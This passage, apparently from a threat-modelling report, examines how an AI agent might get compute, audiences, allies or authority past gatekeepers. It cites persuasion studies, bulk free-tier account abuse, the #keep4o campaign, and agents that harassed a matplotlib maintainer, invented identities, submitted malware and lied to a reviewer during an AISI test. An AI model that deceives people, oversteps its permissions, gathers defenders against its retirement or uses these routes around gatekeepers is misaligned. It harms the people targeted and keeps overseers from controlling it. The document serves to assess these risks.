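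Those connections are the most useful part for an agent. SentinelLABS notes that websites generally trust home IP addresses as belonging to human users. Hugging Face turned away some of OpenAI's agents because their traffic came from an OpenAI server, a clue it would not have had if they had connected through somebody's television box. Okta notes that a website that blocks home IP addresses to stop fake sign-ups risks blocking its real customers.

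Home devices also have enough bandwidth to flood a website with traffic, but they add little computing power. If all ten million performed like Zhou and Freeman's television boxes, they would do the work of 130 to 200 data-centre processors, which is probably less than the thief got from METR's one key.

But the devices' owners often don't know anything is wrong, and the only supplier that could cut them off is their internet provider.

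### Free tiers

AI companies and cloud providers also give away computing power to attract customers. New Gemini accounts start on a free tier, which covers certain models and limits how often customers can use them. Okta reports that in July 2026 Amazon was offering new customers $100 of credit that they could spend on AI models, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Google's cloud service also gives new customers credit, but only after they register a payment card.

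Start-ups can get far more. Google offers some of them up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. Start-ups have to apply, so an agent would need a plausible company and probably a human to speak for it.

For everyone else, the companies limit free use by capping credits and speed and by making it hard to open many accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie. The models that the AI Security Institute tested a year earlier had failed a similar check.

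People get around the rationing by opening accounts in bulk. One reseller that Okta studied, which had 881 users, said openly that it pooled accounts with free Amazon credit and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. At an AI video company with a free trial, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses.

An account opened this way has no rightful owner who might notice a strange bill, so it could last longer than a stolen one. But each is worth so little that an agent would need 3,000 Amazon accounts, each with the full $200 of credit, to match what METR's thief used. It would also have to get every account past the checks on new customers that a stolen key avoids. A free tier is more useful to an agent that needs only a little computing power, such as the one with the leaflet about the bypass.

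## Changing minds by conversation: the persuasion experiments

An agent that cannot buy what it needs might persuade people to provide it. It could gain human labour and an audience this way, and perhaps money or a password, without needing anyone to approve a sale. Experiments between 2024 and 2026 showed that AI models can change people's minds in a few minutes of typed conversation. In almost all of them, though, the researchers paid the participants, whereas an agent would have to find its own listeners.

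### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues by text with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

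A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points in conversations that typically took under ten minutes. An earlier GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than when people only read a 200-word message it had written.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, tested chatbots on voters choosing between real candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model randomly assigned to back either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports modest effects in the United States. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is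 about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard a lot about both candidates.

All these voters knew they were talking to an AI, and according to Nature Asia (2025), they also knew it would try to persuade them. So an agent might not need to hide that it is an AI.

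### Claims, true and false

Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors tested eight strategies for making models more persuasive. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

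Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points.

Training for persuasion added more, at least in open-weight models. The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply will change the listener's mind most. The persuading model then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect by 2.3 points on average. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

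Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is probably right, but their small model relied on a reward model to pick its replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI could have cut off access. An agent avoiding sellers would need an open-weight model to pick the replies, and thousands of recorded conversations to train it on.

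The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate according to fact-checking. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of the settings they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

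The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the team told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. That explanation fits the results well, and it would mean that an agent could mislead many people without planning to lie.

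### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled humans, which neither earlier study did. It ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners, who were not told whether they were typing to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
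| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then scored slightly higher, at 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

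The AI's advantage came from speed. It answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An agent would often face a similar limit, because a stranger reading text messages on a bus will have less patience for 300-word messages than someone paid to sit at a keyboard.

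Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The number a persuader made had almost no connection with whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

### From opinions to actions

An agent usually needs people to act as well as agree. In the last of the four experiments, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People asked by the AI gave an average of about 21 pence more than the control group, and people asked by the canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The sacrifice was small, since participants had only just been promised the pound.

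In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

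Across the conditions, the effects on opinion and on signing showed no clear relationship. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

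An agent that needs helpers can ignore its opponents and look for people who already sympathise with its aim. It may be able to persuade them with almost any reasonable approach.

### How much is left after months

People who talked to GPT-4o in the *Science* experiments kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial shift a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the share at roughly a third for the American voters.

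The contest with debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 people rated the political issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, a follow-up after about four and a half months found no remaining effect on a new decision to donate.

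So one conversation gets an agent a few weeks of somewhat more favourable opinion. To get lasting support, it would have to keep talking to the same people or ask straight away for a signature, money or a favour.

### The secret test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who shifts their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran 34 accounts there that posted AI-generated comments.

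Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go* that models drafted sixteen replies to a post, another model chose the most persuasive, and the account posted it after a random delay. For some replies, the software had guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

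The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had finished. The moderators published the news on 26 April 2025, and the reaction was furious. None of the users had agreed to take part, and the researchers argued that asking them beforehand would have been impractical. The accounts also used false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed examined the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release, and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity in the first person. The identities they looked for included lawyers, trauma counsellors and survivors of abuse or violence. At least some of the models had instructions to disregard the ethics of what they wrote.

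Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. It also made legal demands of the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quoted the moderators' objection that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum without experimenting on non-consenting people.

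The researchers decided not to publish. Their withdrawn draft reportedly found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than human ones, a figure that PC Gamer put in the headline of *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The figure deserves little weight because the humans on the forum were not a matched comparison group and, unlike the AI, did not write sixteen drafts and post the best. The people awarding deltas had also come to the forum asking someone to change their mind.

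The experiment is better evidence about access. Its accounts found listeners without paying for any, which no laboratory study attempted. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users. But the remaining accounts kept the experiment going for four months, until the researchers chose to end it. The experiment earned only about one delta a day. In the terms of the leaflet example, Reddit was a free service whose checks limited the scale of the operation without preventing it.

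### What it costs to find a listener

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation.

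On those figures, the $600,000 of model access stolen from METR would have paid for 12 million conversations, but finding 12 million people to take part would have cost nearly $44 million. Free computing power barely reduces the cost of persuasion, because almost all of the money goes on getting people's attention.

In a second campaign, the advertisement offered a dollar for taking part. It reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

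Political campaigns in 2026 got a similar response rate without paying anyone to reply. Before an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 answered, again about 0.9 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won easily, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the texts helped. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells such services, gave similar figures of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million texts.

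These figures make a rough calculation possible. Suppose an agent contacts a million people.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | Assumption |
| Share who hold a conversation | 1% | Assumption, close to the rates on Meta and in Wisconsin |
| Shift among those people | 10 points | Measured in paid participants, assumed to hold for others |
| Share of the shift left after a month | 40% | Measured in paid participants, assumed to hold for others |
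| Average shift across everyone contacted | 0.04 points | 10 × 0.01 × 0.4 |

If everyone had talked to the agent, as everyone in the laboratory did, the average effect would be 4 points. Only 1 per cent were interested enough to reply, which reduces the average by 99 per cent. Even that 1 per cent probably overstates how many people had a comparable conversation, because it includes those who replied only once or twice, while conversations in the experiments averaged about seven exchanges.

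A small shift on an attitude scale need not change a vote, since someone who moves from 30 to 34 still disagrees. Rand said that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles reported a changed voting intention after the conversation, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. At the American rate, the agent's 10,000 conversations would change about 400 voting intentions, and some of those changes might later fade. Informing people may not change their votes at all. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions about the November 2024 referendums. It improved their understanding of the referendums but had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they voted.

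Chen and colleagues estimate that if half of all American adults saw the advertisement with the dollar offer, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They count a vote as each additional person who supports cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants about a month later. Even if these were real votes, they would be spread across the country, with only about 4,000 of them in the three states whose combined margin of about 43,000 votes decided the 2020 presidential election.

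Their best-known result is that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. This comparison assumes that advertisements lose 99 per cent of their laboratory effect in the real world and that chatbots lose none. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14 per cent of their effect. At that rate, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7, far less than one won by a chatbot. The study also used models from 2024 and early 2025, which were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but they can still only persuade people who respond to them.

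### Who can refuse an agent an audience

The most convenient ways to find an audience to persuade involve buying a service. Meta can reject an advertiser, a texting company can drop a client, and Prolific, the recruitment site that supplied most of the participants in these experiments, can close a researcher's account. Prolific also has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. These companies would refuse an agent without a front, just as a bank would.

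A persuasive model could reach people without a bank, payment network or marketplace by opening free accounts, as the Zurich researchers did, or by taking over accounts that already have followers. Whether either route works depends on platforms' defences against bots. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these defences to get stricter as AI improves, and count them among the main barriers between a persuasive model and its intended audience.

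Sceptics can make a good case that AI persuasion will matter little. Most people ignore the invitation, and the effect on the rest mostly fades. Rivals can use the same models to argue the other side, or try to discredit the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Tappin (2025), argues that researchers should give much more attention to how many people see a message, which implies that even a very persuasive AI would have little influence without an audience.

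The case for worrying starts with cost. A million conversations of fourteen minutes, the median in the contest with debaters, would take about 233,000 hours, or more than a hundred people working full time for a year. At five cents each, a model could hold them all for $50,000. Large political campaigns already talk to that many voters at the door and by phone, but they need many volunteers or paid staff to do it. Rivals may also find it harder to respond than the sceptics expect, because they can't see and answer what a chatbot tells somebody in private as they can a television advertisement.

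The sceptics have the stronger case about an agent starting from nothing. It could produce conversation easily but would have nobody to talk to, and the companies that sell access to audiences could keep it from reaching large numbers of people for quite a while. A model that people already use is in a very different position. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If such a model pursued its own aims, it would not need to buy advertisements or get past spam filters, and only the company running it would be in a position to notice and stop it.

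A small number of people may also be enough. An average shift of 0.04 points is useless for winning an election, but an agent trying to get a server, a signature or a login needs only one person who can provide it. Among the 10,000 people who answered its message, a few might well have already liked its cause. The experiments provide little evidence of how far those few would go, since researchers asked participants for no more than an email address or part of a bonus of a few pounds. The conversations were also mostly single sittings between strangers, whereas people who talk to the same model every day can become attached to it.

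## Unpaid allies and public pressure: GPT-4o's defenders and the matplotlib dispute

A committed ally could give an agent much more than the participants in the persuasion experiments did. Most adults have identity documents, a bank account and a phone number, and can do physical tasks. If one of them quietly opened an account for an agent, the bank would see an ordinary customer. An agent could therefore get almost everything the gatekeepers control by persuading one person, but only in amounts that person could plausibly buy, since a schoolteacher who suddenly rented a thousand processors would still attract questions.

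### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) mentions a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation.

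The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The campaigners were better organised by then. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and described the campaign as a global coalition. OpenAI retired the model on schedule, although its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), said that developers could still buy access through the API.

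Nobody has a good count of the people involved. Lai found 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, written by 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in several languages between August 2025 and March 2026. But the average account in Lai's sample posted nearly four times in nine days, so a few thousand keen people could have written all of Wu's posts over eight months.

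The model had many more users than campaigners. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, which would be several hundred thousand people for a service with several hundred million users. OpenAI had a reason to make the group sound small. Only paying subscribers could choose the model, so its share among them was higher.

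GPT-4o's defenders had motives besides affection. About 27 per cent of the posts that Lai examined expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent concerned work that depended on it. Some posts did both, and in others people objected mainly to having no say. Because the posts were part of a public campaign, people may also have exaggerated their grief.

The campaigners had some power over OpenAI because many of them were its customers. One wrote that it might be time to get used to Gemini. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August was therefore partly a response to ordinary commercial pressure. By February that pressure was weaker because few subscribers still used the model. Keeping it had also become riskier, since families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

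### Whether GPT-4o sought its defenders

There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the campaign. In August 2025 most users had lost access to it before they started protesting, so it could hardly have directed them. The second campaign is harder to judge. Subscribers could talk to the model throughout the two weeks' notice, and some probably asked it to help with their posts and letters. But helping a user write a petition is normal for a chatbot, even when the petition is about the chatbot.

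Training offers a simpler explanation. Companies train chatbots partly on user ratings, which favour replies that people enjoy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. A model trained this way can gain defenders without planning to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. In a post that Wu quotes, an OpenAI employee wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

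A company that wants to switch a model off faces the same protests whether or not the model intended them. Intention matters more for predicting what help an agent could get from its supporters. GPT-4o's defenders posted, signed petitions and threatened to cancel subscriptions, apparently on their own initiative. No one knows how many would have opened a bank account or rented a server if the model had asked.

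Even very devoted users could not have preserved GPT-4o themselves, because only OpenAI had its weights. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked the company to release them, which would have made GPT-4o an open-weight model that nobody could retire. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users took the more modest step of building their own versions. Such a version can imitate GPT-4o's manner with another model, or it can use the original through the API, which leaves it dependent on OpenAI.

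### People who spread AI characters

Some users did more than campaign for their chatbots. In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong, after reading many Reddit posts by people whose chatbots had adopted a mystical character that claimed to be awake. Most of these cases involved GPT-4o. The users posted prompts that would bring up a similar character in other people's chatbots, and texts they hoped future models would learn from. They also started forums, campaigned for AI rights and carried messages between chatbots.

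Users did this work for free, and it brought the characters an audience. The only payment a bank would have seen was the user's $20 a month for ChatGPT, if they had a subscription. Users can also move a character made of text to another company's model, although it may not behave the same way there.

Lopez's evidence cannot show how common this was, because she went looking for such cases and found people who had chosen to post in public. It leaves out users who met a similar character and closed the window. It is also hard to tell who was leading whom, because the posts mix the user's writing with the model's and some of the users were probably playing a game. The word "parasitic" doesn't settle that question, since text can spread without wanting anything, as chain letters did by telling readers to copy them.

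To find out whether the models pushed people into this, a researcher would need whole conversations from before the first public post, preferably from a random sample of users. OpenAI holds such records, but Lopez had to rely on what users published.

### Gifts to Truth Terminal and AI Village

People have also given AI systems money. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, ran a bot called Truth Terminal that posted on X. The investor Marc Andreessen exchanged messages with it and in July sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, with no conditions. That October an unknown person issued a cryptocurrency based on one of the bot's running jokes. The bot promoted it, admirers sent the bot coins, and the bot's holdings soon exceeded $1 million on paper.

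Ayrey controlled the wallet and approved the bot's posts. Andreessen knew a human was behind the bot, and $50,000 is a small sum to him, so he may have been giving to Ayrey's project as much as to the software.

At $2 an hour, $50,000 would rent one data-centre processor for almost three years. Ayrey could have signed up for it with his own name and identity documents. A bot without someone like Ayrey could still have received the bitcoin, but it would have needed a seller that didn't check its identity, such as a reseller of stolen model access.

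The agents in AI Village raised far less, about $2,000. In April 2025 Sage, the nonprofit that runs the project, gave four agents their own computers and email accounts and told them to raise money for charity. The public could watch and offer advice. Donors paid through a fundraising website, which passed the money to the charities, so no agent held any of it. About three-quarters went to Helen Keller International, which works to prevent blindness and malnutrition. Donors could easily have given for the charity's sake, so the total is weak evidence that people would pay for an agent's own upkeep.

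The fundraising website could have stopped the AI Village collection by closing the page, but any supporter could then have opened another in their own name.

### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib volunteer

GPT-4o's defenders came forward without being asked. In the matplotlib dispute of February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun tried to use public opinion against someone who had turned it down.

The dispute concerned matplotlib, a free charting library that volunteers maintain and people download about 130 million times a month. The maintainers had posted a small task, a possible speed improvement, and marked it as suitable for newcomers. The agent submitted code for it through GitHub (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in any contribution.

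Within eight hours, the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched for personal information about him and went through his past work to portray him as a hypocrite. It accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and stated invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised on GitHub and on its blog, but it left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects.

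About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw on the attack took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This is a rough count by the target of the attack, but it suggests that an agent can find sympathisers among strangers within days.

It did not get the agent's code accepted, because none of those sympathisers could approve changes to matplotlib. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

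The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed to have had no part in the attack and to have sent the agent mostly replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack. A file that defined the agent's personality described it as a programming god and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

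Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent attacked him without being told to, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human posed as an agent. The last possibility is plausible. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, which calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent, points out that many apparent agents on the social network Moltbook were people pretending.

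The best evidence for autonomy is the activity record that Shambaugh put together. It shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, which a human could hardly have managed. This makes the 5 per cent possibility, that a human was doing the posting, unlikely. The record is much weaker evidence against the 20 per cent possibility, that the operator told the agent what to do, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any time during those hours and no outsider has seen the messages.

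On any of these accounts, the operator was the ally who made the rest possible:

| What the agent used | Who supplied it | Whether anyone paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models from several companies | The operator | Probably, for at least some of them |
| A virtual machine to run on | The operator | Unclear; it may have been on a computer the operator already owned |
| OpenClaw, the agent software | Its developers | No, it is free |
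| A GitHub account and a blog | GitHub, it appears | Probably not; basic accounts are free |
| Information about Shambaugh | The public internet | No |
| Readers | GitHub users, discussion sites and the press | No |

Access to the models is the only item a seller clearly could have refused. The seller would have had to notice a problem first, and the operator had switched between companies so that none could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when asked through their ordinary websites, but whichever model wrote this one did not refuse.

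Somebody did try to make money from the affair. A RATHBUN cryptocurrency appeared one to two hours after the story began to spread, much as one had for Truth Terminal. Shambaugh suspects it was created by opportunists who had nothing to do with the agent.

No commercial refusal ended the episode. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then went quiet.

### Earning trust with unpaid work

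MJ Rathbun turned on the maintainer within hours. Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning a maintainer over.

In late 2021 Jia Tan began sending useful fixes to xz, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and had written publicly about his poor mental health. In 2022 several accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan, who may be more than one person, became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor the next month while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly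 test versions of Linux systems.

Jia Tan needed an email address, a GitHub account, skill and time. Nobody knows who funded the time, though many researchers suspect a government. Collin gave Jia Tan the right to release new versions of xz because Jia Tan had done good unpaid work. Collin wasn't paid for this, so a bank could not have prevented it.

If an agent's model fitted on one processor rented at $2 an hour, Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal could have paid for it to work around the clock for as long as the xz operation lasted, with money left over. But the model might be retired before the agent finished. Jia Tan took more than 800 days to get from the first fix to the backdoor, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 641 days. An agent with a plan that long would need an open-weight model, or would have to change models on the way, as MJ Rathbun did.

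In July 2026 an agent spent four days attempting something similar to the xz operation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. One agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this activity.

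According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through myNetwork, an open-source project by an unconnected developer. It opened email and GitHub accounts under invented names and submitted a code change containing malware. It also emailed the developer and one other person to try to get them to run malicious files.

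Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and warned the developer. The agent altered the code and claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a satisfied user and vouch for the change. Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion. With help from Claude, which is made by the same company as the attacker's model, he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that he had been right. The developer rejected the change.

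AISI's set-up made all this easier. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet, with the companies' anti-hacking filters switched off, and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Anthropic stressed these "deliberately permissive conditions" in a statement quoted in Egypt Independent's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026). AISI accepts the point and isn't sure how far the agent understood that its targets were real, but the agent came up with the idea of false accounts itself.

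AISI was supplying the computing power, as OpenAI had for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The false identities didn't depend on the institute's money, because email and GitHub accounts are free. When GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts, the agent appealed, and it still had other accounts.

These invented users served the same purpose as the accounts that had put pressure on Collin. An agent with no real allies can make some up, and on a small project two or three users can look like a consensus. Inventing someone with a passport and a bank account is harder, so this works only where people judge by what they read on a screen.

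Rules about AI contributions would not have caught either attempt. The matplotlib volunteers turned MJ Rathbun away because its profile showed it was an agent, whereas Jia Tan and the Mythos 5 agent passed as ordinary programmers. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In the myNetwork case, that vigilance came from a student and a developer, both unpaid. Volunteers like these have limited time, and Shambaugh reports that agents are already straining it by sending projects like his a surge of poor code to review.

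## Authority granted by an institution: Albania's AI minister

A government can give an AI system far more power by decree than Jia Tan gained in more than two years of work to control one free program. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". In a tender, companies bid for a government contract, so Rama was proposing to let software help decide who gets public money.

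### What Diella was in law

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

Rama announced Diella as a minister, but the legal documents gave it only a title, with no legal existence or vote. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that President Bajram Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether an AI minister violated the constitution. On 15 September he approved a cabinet of 16 people that did not include Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual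 minister", and that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person.

Three days later, Rama played parliament a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Channels TV reported that their leader, Sali Berisha, who faces corruption accusations, asked "Who will control Diella?" and promised to go to the Constitutional Court. No ruling appears to have followed. The court might have had little to strike down, because the decree gave the power to Rama.

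The decree also largely answers Berisha's question. Rama controls Diella, and AKSHI, which runs it, is under his authority too.

### What Diella has decided

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. A month after the appointment, DW found no sign that it had a real decision-making role, and an information technology specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" Rama said, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He was presenting a different platform, on which AI will process start-ups' grant applications. That work may be closer to handing out public money than anything Diella is known to have done.

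In October 2025 Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. He aims to have procurement run entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the economy minister's more modest target. She planned to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, so it was evidently not doing that work when she spoke.

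On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual, krahas “Diellës”* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported the same day that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. Analysing risk gives software much less power than awarding contracts, but the difference could nearly disappear if officials stopped reading the bids that the software marked as safe.

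### The investigation at AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors made public an investigation into rigged tenders at AKSHI. Vox News' *How "Diella" was used by Kremlin propaganda to spread disinformation* notes that pro-Kremlin outlets had been spreading false stories about Diella only weeks earlier, but this investigation was real. The agency's director and deputy director were soon under house arrest.

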